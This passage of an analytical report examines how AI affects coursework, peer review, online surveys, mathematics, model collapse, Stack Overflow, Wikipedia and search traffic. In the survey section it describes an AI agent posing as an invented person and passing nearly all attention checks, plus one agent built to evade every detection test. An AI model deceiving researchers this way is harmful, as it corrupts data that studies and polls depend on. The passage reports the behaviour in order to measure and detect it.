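The burden falls partly on candidates who live far from a centre, have a disability or can't easily take a day off. Oral exams are harder to cheat in than essays, but examining 300 students for twenty minutes each takes 100 hours of staff time, or 200 with a second examiner. An AI examiner might cost much less, and the recruitment experiment gives some reason to think that people would put up with one. But a job interview only has to find someone suitable, and the experiment didn't test whether an AI can rank students fairly, as an exam must.

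Exams give students a reason to study, but they don't replace the practice students used to get from writing essays. A department that drops essays because it can't trust the grades may make its certificates trustworthy again but teach students less. It could keep essays as ungraded practice. That would remove the main reason to cheat, but also one of the main reasons to do the work.

Universities can recover most of this by returning to supervised exams, which they relied on for generations and still have people to set and mark. For now, then, unsupervised coursework looks like a case of decline rather than collapse. The dissertation is harder to replace, because it is meant to show that a student can work on one problem for months, and no exam can test that. A supervisor who discussed the work with the student every fortnight would soon know whether the student had done it, and would also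 be teaching, but few departments have enough staff to do this for everyone.

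## Peer review and research when AI writes and reads the papers

Before a journal or conference publishes a scientific paper, it usually asks a few other researchers in the field to review it. The reviewers catch mistakes and suggest improvements, and their verdicts help editors choose which papers to publish. Other scientists then rely on that choice when they decide what to read and trust. AI now helps write many papers and many reviews, and it could make peer review better at finding mistakes but worse at choosing papers.

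Peer review was never a very reliable way to choose papers. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) describes how NeurIPS, a large AI conference, tested its reviewing in 2014 and 2021 by sending about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. Each time, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other had accepted. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 2014 committees disagreed on about a quarter of all the papers. Together, these figures imply that each committee accepted about a quarter of its papers (2 × ¼ × ½ = ¼). If both had chosen at random, each would have rejected about three quarters of the papers the other accepted. The committees therefore did better than chance, but luck could still plausibly explain a rejection.

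### More papers and smoother prose

ICLR, another big AI conference, received 11,603 submissions for 2025 and 19,490 for 2026, according to Slashdot's *Major AI Conference Flooded With Peer Reviews Written Fully By AI* (2025), which summarises a report in *Nature*. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that submissions to a third conference, AAAI, rose from about 15,000 to more than 30,000, and that AAAI had to recruit over 28,000 people to review and select them, nearly three times as many as the year before. AI research is booming, so these numbers don't show how much of the growth comes from people writing papers with AI.

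*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a study in *Science*, left out the core AI fields for this reason. The team examined 2.1 million papers posted online between January 2018 and June 2024. They had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023, compared its choice of words with the originals, and used the difference to spot later abstracts that AI had probably helped to write. After a researcher's first such paper, their output rose 36 per cent on arXiv (mostly physics, mathematics and computer science), 53 per cent on bioRxiv (biology) and 60 per cent on SSRN (social science and law), compared with similar researchers who showed no sign of using AI. Researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions gained the most, between 43 and 89 per cent, presumably because writing in English had been holding them back.

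These figures probably overstate AI's effect. Someone having a productive year posts more papers, so they are more likely to post one the detector flags. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge that the date of adoption may depend on productivity, and they don't claim to have shown cause and effect.

Their finding about prose matters more for peer review. They scored each abstract's complexity by the length of its words and sentences, and checked whether a journal or conference had published the paper by June 2024. More complex writing went with a better chance of publication among papers without signs of AI, but a worse chance among AI-assisted papers. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024 showed the same reversal.

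Good prose used to be a rough sign of careful work, and busy reviewers and editors relied on it to judge papers quickly. They can't be sure which papers involved AI, so they can now infer little from complex writing. Kusumegi and colleagues worry that editors will rely instead on authors' reputations and universities, which would hurt the researchers whom AI has helped most.

These findings don't show that scientists are doing less good research. Those who adopted AI cited books about 12 per cent more often, and slightly newer and less famous papers, so they may be reading more widely. Publication is also an imperfect measure of quality, as the NeurIPS experiments showed. Today's models are so much better than those of mid-2024 that the relationship between prose and quality may have changed again.

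### A fifth of the reviews at one conference

In November 2025 several researchers noticed that their ICLR reviews were oddly long and included requests for strange statistical tests. One of them, Graham Neubig of Carnegie Mellon University, offered a reward to anyone who would check all the reviews for AI text. Pangram Labs, which sells a detector, screened about 75,800 reviews. It classed 15,899 of them, or 21 per cent, as fully AI-generated and found some use of AI in more than half (Emi, 2025, *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*).

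Pangram estimated the detector's error rate by running it on ICLR reviews from 2022, when people must have written nearly all of them without AI. It wrongly labelled about 1 in 1,000 as lightly edited by AI, 1 in 10,000 as heavily edited, and none as fully AI-generated. Even an error rate of 1 in 10,000 would produce only about eight false alarms among 75,800 reviews, too few to explain the result.

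Reviews from 2022 can't show how the detector classifies mixed cases, though, such as when a reviewer reads the paper closely, makes notes in Korean and asks a chatbot to turn them into an English review. Some of the 21 per cent may be reviews of this kind.

Emi doubts that many reviewers are using AI only to phrase their own opinions, because then AI-generated reviews should give about the same scores as human ones. They averaged 4.4, against 4.1 for fully human reviews, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025). This is suggestive, but people who hand over their reviews to AI may have been more generous to start with, or less interested.

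Each paper had about four reviews. If the AI-generated ones were spread at random, about 60 per cent of papers received at least one and about a fifth received two or more.

ICLR (2025) responded within days by restating its rules. Authors and reviewers may use AI, but they must say so and take responsibility for what it produces. Reviewers who submit false claims or invented references can have their own papers rejected without review, according to *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows*. This penalty depends on visible mistakes, so as models make fewer of them, it will catch fewer reviewers who haven't read the paper.

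The site arXiv, where researchers post papers before review, also tightened its rules that autumn. Its computer science section had been receiving large numbers of survey articles and opinion pieces, and it began to require that a journal or conference accept them first. This requirement works only if reviewers for those journals and conferences still read the submissions.

### Whether AI reviewers do the job better

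ICLR had run a more encouraging experiment a year earlier. Thakkar and colleagues built a system that read human reviews and privately advised reviewers on how to improve them, for example by naming a missing comparison instead of calling the experiments weak. They randomly assigned about half of the 44,831 reviews for ICLR 2025 to receive this advice. Of the reviewers who got it, 26.6 per cent revised their reviews, against 9.4 per cent in the control group. Authors' replies to reviewers in the advice group were 6 per cent longer, and those reviewers wrote longer answers back.

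Two AI researchers then compared 100 revised reviews with the originals, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89 per cent of the time. But Thakkar and colleagues had picked these 100 from reviews whose writers followed most of the advice. Revised reviews were also about 80 words longer on average, and other research has found that people tend to rate longer reviews more highly. The papers' acceptance rate hardly changed (32.3 per cent with advice and 30.8 without, a difference that could be chance). So the advice made some reviews clearer, but the trial didn't test whether reviewers caught more mistakes or chose better papers.

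Kim and colleagues tested reviews written entirely by AI. They recruited 45 scientists, who spent 469 hours judging 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers and from three AI systems. For each paper, the scientists also chose the best and worst human reviewer.

| | Best human reviewer | Worst human reviewer | GPT-5.2 |
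|---|---|---|---|
| Criticisms that were correct | 92.3% | 79.1% | 86.2% |
| Importance of the correct ones (0 to 2) | 1.39 | 1.30 | 1.61 |
| Correct, important and well supported | 48.2% | 36.2% | 60.0% |
| Number in the row above, over all ratings | 544 | 244 | 259 |

GPT-5.2 beat the best human reviewer on the measure in the third row, which is a hard test because the scientists chose that reviewer after reading the reviews. In the bottom row, the best human still gave authors about twice as many useful comments, because the AI systems could make at most five criticisms per paper, while human reviewers made nearly nine on average. A reviewer limited to five points will naturally leave out the trivial ones. Without the limit, GPT-5.2 might have added useful comments or only padding.

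AI reviewers have also done well at a real conference. AAAI gave each of 22,977 submissions for 2026 one AI review, clearly labelled and without a score, alongside the usual human ones. The reviews took less than a day to produce and cost under a dollar each. In a survey with 5,834 responses, people rated AI reviews above human ones on six of nine criteria, with the biggest advantage in finding technical errors. They also thought the AI reviews contained more errors and more quibbles about small points. About half of the reviewers and organisers who answered said the AI had missed something a human would probably have caught. Authors liked the AI reviews more than reviewers did, but only 575 of the responses about AI reviews came from authors, and they probably found it easier to like reviews that couldn't get their papers rejected.

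Other researchers have planted mistakes in papers to see how many of them AI reviewers find. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 mistakes in ten psychology papers. The best system found 71, and all the systems together found 93. The other seven were all omissions, such as a deleted statement that the researchers had reported everything they measured. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), which covers eight subject areas, the best system found 71.6 per cent of the planted mistakes.

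A reviewer could score well on such tests by objecting to everything, and Litvak didn't count false alarms. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) reports false-alarm rates below 10 per cent for most of the twelve systems it tested on papers in astrophysics and machine learning. But human reviewers didn't review the same papers in these tests, so the results can't show that AI finds more mistakes than people do. Most human reviewers are unpaid and short of time, so it would be surprising if they found 71 in 100 mistakes.

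### Several reviews from the same model

Conferences ask for several reviews because different people notice different things. Suppose each of three reviewers has an even chance of spotting a serious flaw. If they work independently, all three will miss it one time in eight. If they paste the paper into the same chatbot, all three could miss it half the time, and the conference will still receive three reviews.

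Some evidence suggests that AI reviewers tend to find the same problems and miss the same ones. Litvak ran the general-purpose models three times on the same papers, and the extra runs found no further errors. Kim and colleagues found that two AI reviewers shared about 21 per cent of their criticisms, even when they came from different companies, compared with 3 per cent for two human reviewers. Three AI reviewers together raised only 46 per cent of the points that human reviewers had raised. Replacing one human reviewer with an AI hardly reduced the variety of criticisms, but replacing all of them would reduce it.

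AAAI's use of AI looks like reform because its editors knew which review came from AI and still had the human ones. ICLR's problem is more worrying because an editor with four reviews might have had only two or three independent opinions without knowing it.

AI may nevertheless be able to rank papers. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* reports that AI reviews already track human judgments of quality well, as measured by acceptance decisions and citations. But that check works only if people still make their own judgments. If human reviewers increasingly submit AI scores, agreement between human and AI reviews will rise whether or not either is right.

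Emi describes a dilemma from the economist Alex Imas. If AI reviews are good enough, conferences should automate the whole process and stop pretending that humans do it. If human judgment matters, conferences have to punish people who pass off AI reviews as their own, but checking an AI review's quality takes about as much work as reviewing the paper. AAAI's labelled reviews avoid part of the dilemma, as long as the human reviewers don't secretly use AI too.

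Nobody has yet shown that ICLR 2026 accepted worse papers than earlier conferences did. On present evidence, peer review is probably getting better at catching mistakes and advising authors, but its verdicts are becoming harder to interpret. Conferences could reverse much of this partial decline.

### Surveys that may not measure people

AI can also affect research before anyone writes a paper. Psychologists, economists and political scientists collect much of their data from people who are paid small sums to answer online surveys. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025, *PNAS*), an AI agent answered surveys while posing as an invented person. It passed 99.8 per cent of 6,000 attention checks, which researchers use to screen out bots and careless people, and its answers were consistent with one another.

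If such agents were common, a survey could reach its target number of responses and produce tidy data without measuring anyone's opinions. This would be a clear loss of function rather than a drop in quality.

But critics replied that the experiment didn't show how many agents are doing this, only what one can do. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, point out that a fraudster would also have to open accounts on a survey platform, keep up a believable history and avoid its identity checks. *PNAS* rejected their reply. Two of the five have worked for or advised Prolific, a survey platform.

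Prolific also funded a study that found that fewer than 1 per cent of about 4,800 responses from twelve companies probably came from AI. On a thirteenth platform, Amazon's Mechanical Turk, the figure was about 16 per cent. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, Westwood objected that Prolific had a financial interest in the result and hadn't let outsiders test its detector.

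The best evidence so far comes from Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), who published *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* in October. They first gave their detection tests to 211 people in person, and 2.4 per cent failed. They then ran the survey on seven platforms, where the failure rate ranged from 6 per cent on Prolific to 41 per cent on Mechanical Turk. If the tests catch every AI agent and wrongly flag 2.4 per cent of people, the true share of AI is

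$$\frac{p - 0.024}{1 - 0.024},$$

where $p$ is the failure rate. That gives about 4 per cent for Prolific and 40 per cent for Mechanical Turk. Both are rough, since each platform supplied at most 205 responses and some people may have failed because they pasted in text or looked up answers.

Responses that failed the tests also changed the results. Zhang and colleagues asked how ethical it is to use AI to fill in surveys, and the average answer was 2.33 on Mechanical Turk and 0.86 among people tested in person. After they removed the suspect responses, the Mechanical Turk average fell to 1.22, which was no longer significantly different from the in-person average.

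One agent, whose designer knew all the tests, was never caught. It cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1, so nobody would use it to earn money. But someone who wanted to distort a political poll might be willing to pay that, and AI keeps getting cheaper.

It is also unclear how much of the damage AI has caused. Mechanical Turk had trouble with bots for years. In the Prolific study, the suspect responses were less consistent than those of real chatbots, which suggests that they came from older, scripted bots. *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a global trade in survey accounts. Researchers who use the better platforms and test their data can still measure people, but others may already be publishing results that don't describe any real group of people.

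### Mathematics

Computers can now confirm that a mathematical proof is right before any person understands it. This is the opposite of the problem in most sciences, where a paper that nobody has checked may be wrong.

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, produced with the company's model Claude in about six weeks. The proof also settles the original Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old problem about prime numbers. It consists of about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and members of the Lean community confirmed that it passes. According to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026), people had not yet had time to understand it.

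If the purpose of mathematics is to find out which statements are true, this is one of the best years for it. Etingof and Gerovitch write in *Mathematics of the Future* (2026) that AI can now produce a decent result, sometimes an excellent one, within an hour, and they call this extremely exciting for the growth of mathematical knowledge. Baker, who has used AI to prove new theorems, calls it "a fantastic tool" in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026). Engineers and physicists can use a result even if no one finds its proof enlightening.

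But Etingof and Gerovitch also think that mathematicians should stop trying to compete with machines at producing theorems, and that their main task is to preserve people's ability to develop, understand and explain mathematics. Baker similarly asks what needs protecting before it is "irreversibly destroyed". By this standard, producing 17 million lines that nobody understands is only the start of the mathematical work.

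Other mathematicians want to keep AI out. *Math after AI* (2026) quotes a call by Weinreich for "total opposition to artificial mathematics", including jobs reserved for people who avoid AI. It contrasts this with Terence Tao's view that mathematicians have to let go of some conventional assumptions about intellect. It also warns against hoping that AI will never write explanations or build theories. If AI can explain its proofs well, people could understand more mathematics, including the Riemann proof.

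They would still have to want to learn it. *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) reports a survey, taken before the Riemann proof, of 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers from nearly 60 institutions. About 70 per cent said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen. Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026) adds that 76.3 per cent expected more difficulty getting an academic post.

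These answers don't mean that 70 per cent will leave. The figure would include someone whose chance of staying fell from 90 to 85 per cent, and worried people were probably more likely to answer a questionnaire that spread from one department to others. Fewer academic posts could also hurt mathematicians without hurting mathematics. Washington University in St. Louis' *What Happens to Mathematicians When AI Can Do the Math?* makes this distinction, and argues that AI could disrupt careers without damaging the function of mathematics, or could hollow out that function while careers look much the same.

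If the function of mathematics is human understanding, a shortage of young mathematicians matters because it takes years to train someone who can follow a hard proof. Mathematics could then resemble the mountain ash forest, which has plenty of old trees but too few young ones to replace them. If the function is only to produce proofs, the shortage matters much less, provided AI can also choose problems worth solving.

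Mathematicians disagree about which of these their subject is for, and more proofs won't settle the disagreement. Departments can still affect the outcome through how they judge young researchers. They currently rely largely on papers, which AI can now help anyone write. Etingof and Gerovitch propose relying more on talks, discussion and oral exams, where candidates have to explain the mathematics and answer questions about it.

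## Public information: websites, reference works and models trained on their own output

Most people learn about science and nearly everything else second-hand, from news sites, encyclopedias, search engines and now chatbots. Writers often call these sources collectively an "information ecosystem", usually without saying what it includes or what it would have to lose to count as collapsed. *Wikimedia, the commons, and the new AI knowledge loop* (Tarkowski and Valdelli, 2026) defines it as the institutions, infrastructure and people that together produce, preserve and distribute knowledge. This definition is clearer but still very broad, since it covers everything from village libraries to Google.

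A stricter test needs functions that someone could check. Four plausible ones are producing new knowledge, correcting errors, helping people tell reliable sources from unreliable ones, and preserving knowledge that few people ever need. AI can help with one and harm another. A chatbot that tells a farmer what is wrong with their maize may spread existing knowledge better than a library does, but it doesn't produce new knowledge. Public information is also too broad to assess as a whole, because an average could hide the decline of local newspapers if encyclopedias were doing well.

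Public information resembles an ecosystem in one respect, which is that its parts depend on each other. Newspapers supply Wikipedia with sources, search engines send it readers, some readers become editors, and AI companies train models on what the editors write. If one of these activities stopped, there might be no visible damage for years.

### How a model collapses

Shumailov and colleagues (2024) gave the best-known account of such damage. They trained a small language model on human text, trained a second model on the first model's output, and so on. The models got worse, an effect the researchers called model collapse. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), they distinguish an early stage, in which the models lose rare material, from a late stage, in which the output has little of the original text's variety.

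A simple case shows why this happens. Draw $M$ numbers from a normal distribution with variance $\sigma_0^2$. Fit a new normal distribution to them by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make those numbers most probable. Then draw $M$ numbers from the fitted distribution and repeat. The fitted variance is the average squared distance of the numbers from their own mean. Because the numbers lie closer to their own mean than to the true one, the fitted variance is too small, on average by a factor of $1 - 1/M$. After $n$ rounds,

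$$E[\sigma_n^2] = \sigma_0^2\left(1 - \frac{1}{M}\right)^n.$$

With 100 numbers and 100 rounds, about 37 per cent of the variance is left on average. A few unusually wide runs pull that figure up, and a typical run keeps only about 13 per cent. The textbook correction, dividing by $M-1$ instead of $M$, holds the average steady, but a typical run still loses nearly two thirds of its variance.

When models train on their own output, rare cases disappear first. Suppose that out of 100 web pages about back pain, 20 mention exercise and one mentions a rare spinal infection. A model learns these proportions perfectly and writes 100 new pages. The chance that none of them mentions the infection is $0.99^{100}$, or 37 per cent. The chance that none mentions exercise is $0.8^{100}$, or about two in ten billion. If the infection is missing from the new pages, a model that learns only from them can't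 bring it back. Yet every page reads sensibly, and someone who checked a few would find nothing wrong.

Model collapse can take a long time. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) finds that the time a model takes to forget a word is roughly proportional to how often the word appeared in the original text. In the example with normal distributions, drawing a million numbers per round would leave 99.99 per cent of the variance after 100 rounds. But real models also have other sources of error. As *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) explains, a model may be unable to represent the pattern in its data, or its training may fail to find the best fit, and more data doesn't necessarily fix either problem.

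### Keeping the original data

Shumailov trained a chain of models and discarded the human text after the first round. Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that this was unnecessary. Their models headed towards collapse when new output replaced the old data in every round, but did not collapse when the new output was added to the old data. This held for text, images and the shapes of molecules.

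The reason is easiest to see if each model only has to estimate an average. A model that sees nothing but the last model's output adds a new error of the same size each time, so after $G$ rounds the variance of the estimate is $G$ times what it was after the first. If every model keeps all the earlier data, the newest batch makes up only $1/G$ of the total, and its error counts for that much less. The variance then grows by a factor of

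$$1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \dots + \frac{1}{G^2} < \frac{\pi^2}{6} \approx 1.64.$$

*Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) takes its name from this limit. After 1,000 rounds, only one number in a thousand is real, but the variance is still less than 1.64 times its starting value. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves a similar result for a wide class of models under standard statistical assumptions. It also constructs artificial cases in which the assumptions fail and the models collapse arbitrarily fast, even though they keep all the data.

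*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) concludes that collapse generally persists unless the synthetic share of the data shrinks to zero. This seems to contradict Gerstgrasser and colleagues, mostly because the two papers measure different things. Gerstgrasser and colleagues consider collapse avoided if the error stops growing, while *Strong Model Collapse* uses the word for any model whose error no longer shrinks with more data. "Collapse" seems too strong a word for a model that has only stopped improving, since such a model is much better than one that produces gibberish.

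The web is closer to the case in which data accumulate, because old pages and books don't disappear when a chatbot writes new ones. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes how AI companies deliberately train on synthetic text to make up for a shortage of human text. Their models have kept improving. So model collapse probably doesn't describe the leading models well.

But these reassuring results assume that what the models are learning about doesn't change. An archive of text from before 2022 can preserve what people knew about a rare infection, but it can't show that regulators withdrew a drug last month, so keeping old data doesn't replace the people who find out new things.

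Answers can also narrow without retraining. Many chatbots now search the web before they reply, and *RAG Collapse* (2026) finds that a model's answers become less varied when it retrieves documents it wrote. A journalist who asks ChatGPT for the best films and writes an article around its list could have the same effect. Software that detects AI text wouldn't flag the article, because a person wrote it.

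### When people stop looking

Peterson's theory of "knowledge collapse" is about people, and it would apply even if the models never got worse. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) quotes Peterson's definition, a progressive narrowing of "the set of information available to humans", and links it to chatbots becoming easier to use than alternatives such as libraries.

Suppose a chatbot gives the mainstream view of a question in a minute, while an afternoon in a library would also turn up minority views. Someone will go to the library only if the extra knowledge seems worth the afternoon. As chatbots get easier to use, fewer people go. The books are still on the shelves, but after a while hardly anyone knows enough about what is in them to judge whether the trip would be worthwhile. Fewer people then write about the minority views, so the next chatbot has less material on them to learn from.

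AI's effect on public knowledge depends largely on whether chatbots give only the mainstream view. If people can get an obscure view just by asking for it, AI makes rare knowledge easier to find and broadens public knowledge instead of narrowing it. But people would still have to at least suspect that there was something to ask about.

*Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) connects the problem to Rogers' paradox, an older result about copying. Finding things out takes more effort than copying, so people copy until too few of them are checking the facts to keep the copies up to date. The group ends up no better off than if nobody had copied. Collins and colleagues simulated a population that could also copy from an AI system, which in turn learned from the population. The paradox persisted unless people whose copied answer had failed went back and learned for themselves. That should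 work well in programming, where a bad answer usually produces an error message, but it may not work in history, where a wrong date can go unnoticed forever.

*Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) criticises a related model, in which AI saves people the effort that used to produce shared knowledge. The model's result depends on how much people reduce their effort as AI improves, which nobody has measured for it. The model also assumes that AI can't produce general knowledge, which is hard to maintain now that AI proves major theorems. *Cognitive Commons* still treats the risk as real, and recommends investing in the institutions that collect and check what people know.

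### Stack Overflow

Programmers used to take their problems to Stack Overflow, a website where anyone could ask a question and other programmers answered it and voted on the answers. KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026) gives the number of new questions in selected months, taken from a public query of the site's database.

| Month | New questions |
|---|---|
| March 2014 (the peak) | 207,169 |
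| November 2022 (ChatGPT released) | 109,120 |
| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

The query leaves out deleted questions, and moderators have had longer to delete the older ones, so the real fall is probably a little steeper. The number of questions had already fallen by nearly half before ChatGPT came out, which many users blame on moderators and other users scolding beginners and closing their questions as duplicates. But AI is the obvious explanation for most of the fall since then. In the site's own surveys, the share of developers using AI tools rose from 44 per cent in 2023 to 79 per cent in 2025, according to Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026).

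For a programmer with an error message, an AI assistant can replace Stack Overflow and is usually an improvement, because it answers in seconds and is never rude. But Stack Overflow also produced a public record, which a conversation with a chatbot does not. Someone who had the same problem two years later could find the answer, the objections to it, and perhaps a note that it no longer worked in a newer version of the software.

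Stack Overflow says that people are exaggerating its death. Its head of community, quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), argues that critics confuse a change in how people access knowledge with the disappearance of that knowledge. In the company's 2026 survey, 64 per cent of respondents visited the site less often for simple questions, but developers also reported asking harder ones and using the site to check AI answers. The site's archive also helps to train AI models.

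This is a fair defence of the site's archive, but a weaker defence of its future. The site now gets less than 1 per cent as many questions as in November 2022. Many of the missing questions were probably duplicates, so the site must have lost less new knowledge than the fall in questions implies, but it would be surprising if 99 in 100 had been worthless. The people who wrote the best answers are leaving as well. The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026) reports that Kenny Ching of the University of Auckland followed 24,304 contributors for 17 months and found that those with the highest reputations were withdrawing disproportionately. Their departure would make the site hard to revive, because people have little reason to ask difficult questions if nobody there can answer them.

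Whether chatbots have also replaced the record depends on whether they can work without it. According to KIberblick, it is an open question whether models can learn new software from its manual and source code alone. There is some reason for optimism, since programs can be run to see if they work. An AI agent that tries a fix and finds that it passes a test has learned something new, rather than repeating another model's guess. If agents published what they learned, they could renew the record themselves, and Stack Overflow has started a trial service for this purpose.

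For now, the site is in plain decline as a place to ask questions. Its archive is closer to hidden collapse, since people and models still use it but hardly anyone adds to it. The number of new questions is public, but a programmer who gets good answers from a chatbot has no particular reason to check it.

### Wikipedia

Wikipedia is in much better condition. It had over 66 million articles in December 2025 and received an average of 5.7 edits per second in 2024, according to *Wikipedia at 25* (Seets, Lieb and Smith, 2026). But people are reading it less. Tarkowski and Valdelli report that human page views fell by 8 per cent in 2025 and by another 11.7 per cent on average in the first five months of 2026. There were 12.4 billion in May 2026, the lowest monthly figure since the series began in 2015.

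The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia, has to filter out bots to count human readers. Digital Watch's *Wikipedia faces traffic decline as AI and social video reshape online search* explains that the foundation noticed the 8 per cent fall only after it improved its filter and found that bots had produced much of an earlier surge in traffic. Because some bots disguise themselves, the true number of human readers could be lower still.

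The Wikimedia Foundation warns in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors* that fewer readers could eventually mean fewer editors and donors. Henner (2026), a former chair of the foundation's board, reports in the personal essay *Wikipedia at 25* that new registrations fell from 317,000 a month in 2016 to 202,000 in 2025, while the number of edits rose 37 per cent. Henner thinks the encyclopedia is better than ever but has too few people maintaining it. Much of this change happened before ChatGPT existed, and Henner mainly blames a shift in how young people look for information, which left Wikipedia with a problem that AI then made worse.

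Wikipedia, like the mountain ash forest, may be running short of replacements. In its draft plan for 2026–27, the Wikimedia Foundation says that the most active administrators and other senior volunteers are not being replaced fast enough. Registration numbers don't show whether there is a shortage, because most people who register never become regular editors. Even if only one in 100 did, Wikipedia would gain about 24,000 editors a year, compared with the foundation's estimate of 273,000 in all. It would be more useful to know how long editors stay and how many newcomers go on to senior roles.

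The number of articles in a Wikipedia edition is a poor guide to how many active users it has. The edition in Cebuano, a language of the southern Philippines, has the most articles after English. It has about 6 million, twice as many as the German edition, because a computer program wrote many of them, but it has relatively few active users. Automation can also be useful. Approved bots, which make nearly 40 per cent of Wikipedia's edits, fix links, update statistics and remove vandalism.

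AI may also be bringing Wikipedia's content to more people. The Wikimedia Foundation estimates that 1.5 billion people read it on the site and 5 billion use it in some form. The Foundation reached the larger figure by assuming that 90 per cent of internet users see Wikipedia material in search results or elsewhere.

Fewer people visit Wikipedia, but it has not yet declined as an encyclopedia. Chatbots can't fully replace it while they rely on its editors to keep the facts up to date.

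### Search engines that answer the question

Google began showing AI Overviews, which are AI-written answers above the usual links, to all its American users in May 2024. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) measured the effect on Wikipedia by comparing visits from search engines to about 500,000 English articles with those to the same articles in German and French. Readers of the German and French versions mostly live in countries that didn't get AI Overviews by default until 2025. By the end of 2024, the English articles had lost about 5 per cent of their search visits relative to the German and French ones, or roughly 100 million visits a month.

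Only about 40 per cent of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, so if the whole effect came from American readers, they made 12 to 14 per cent fewer visits from search. The estimate is also unsettled, since an earlier version of the study put the overall effect at about 15 per cent. Southern (2026), in *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic*, reports that Google disputes how the study measures traffic.

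*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) cites a survey of premium publishers, and Tarkowski and Valdelli cite figures for news sites and for Google searches in general. The methods differ a good deal.

| What changed | By how much | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Search visits to English Wikipedia | Down about 5% because of AI Overviews | Comparison with the same articles in German and French |
| Google visits to premium publishers | Down 10% (median) over eight weeks in mid-2025 | Survey of publishers, compared with a year earlier |
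| Google visits to news sites | Down 33% in a year | Traffic data from Chartbeat, an analytics company |
| Clicks on search results | About half as many when an AI summary appears | Comparison of searches with and without a summary, by Pew Research Center |

Only the Wikipedia study was designed to separate the effect of AI Overviews from other causes. The publishers may have lost visits for other reasons, such as a quieter year for news. The Pew comparison probably exaggerates the effect, because Google tends to show summaries for questions that a short answer can settle, and people would click less on those anyway. But Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan describe a two-week experiment with 1,000 people by Agarwal and Sen, which found that AI Overviews substantially reduce clicks. It is therefore fairly clear that AI Overviews reduce clicks, but not by how much.

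Traffic to Spanish publishers fell when Google News became unavailable in Spain, although publishers had feared that the service would take their readers. Google's AI Overviews may also help some sites. Zhang and others found that Reddit, a discussion site that Overviews often cite, had more comments and more commenters after the summaries appeared. An AI summary that sends readers to its source can help keep that source supplied with new material.

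An AI summary that tells someone how long to boil an egg replaces a visit to a cookery website, and few people will be worse off. But a summary of local news can report what a council decided only if somebody attended the meeting or read the minutes. If income from the lost visits used to pay for a reporter, the summary is displacing the reporting it depends on. The figures in the table are evidence of lost visits and presumably lost income, but not yet of lost reporting, because none of them counts reporters or stories.

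### How much of the web AI writes

Any estimate of the share of new web pages written by AI is uncertain, because it has to rely on detection software. Suppose a detector flags 30 per cent of new pages and wrongly flags 5 per cent of those that people wrote. If it catches 80 per cent of AI-written pages, the true share is $(0.30 - 0.05)/(0.80 - 0.05)$, or 33 per cent. If it catches only half of them, the true share is 56 per cent. Testing the detector on pages written by older models won't show how often it misses pages written by the newest ones.

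The share of pages written by AI matters less than what those pages replace and whether anyone checks them. A few hundred bad pages in a language with very little text online can do much more harm than a thousand AI-written pages that nobody reads.

Tarkowski and Valdelli report that editors of four African-language Wikipedias think 40 to 60 per cent of their articles are uncorrected machine translations. In September 2025, the administrators of the Greenlandic Wikipedia closed it because they believed AI-generated content was harming the language. These small editions are often the only structured source in their language, so AI developers train on them. A model trained on badly written Greenlandic articles can then reproduce their errors when people use it to write new ones.

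This is probably the closest real example of models learning from their own output. Keeping the old text offers less protection here, because it limits how much the first model's error can grow, but that error is already large when the model had hardly any text to learn from. The closure doesn't prove that the Greenlandic edition collapsed, because it may never have had enough fluent editors to work properly. In the editions that are still open, the number of articles can keep rising, and someone using the site to learn the language would miss mistakes that a fluent reader would notice at once.

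## Courts, public agencies and the argument that AI destroys institutions

A wrong court ruling usually does more harm than a wrong web page, because somebody has to obey it. The losing side needs to find out why it lost and to reach a person who can correct a mistake. The most sweeping argument that AI will take this away is Hartzog and Silbey's *How AI Destroys Institutions*, which the *UC Law Journal* published in 2026. It runs roughly as follows:

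1. Institutions such as law, higher education and the press depend on expertise, on decisions that people can question, and on relationships between the people who work in them.
2. AI wears away all of these when people use it as its makers intend.
3. Safeguards won't prevent this, because people who are short of time and money will get round them.
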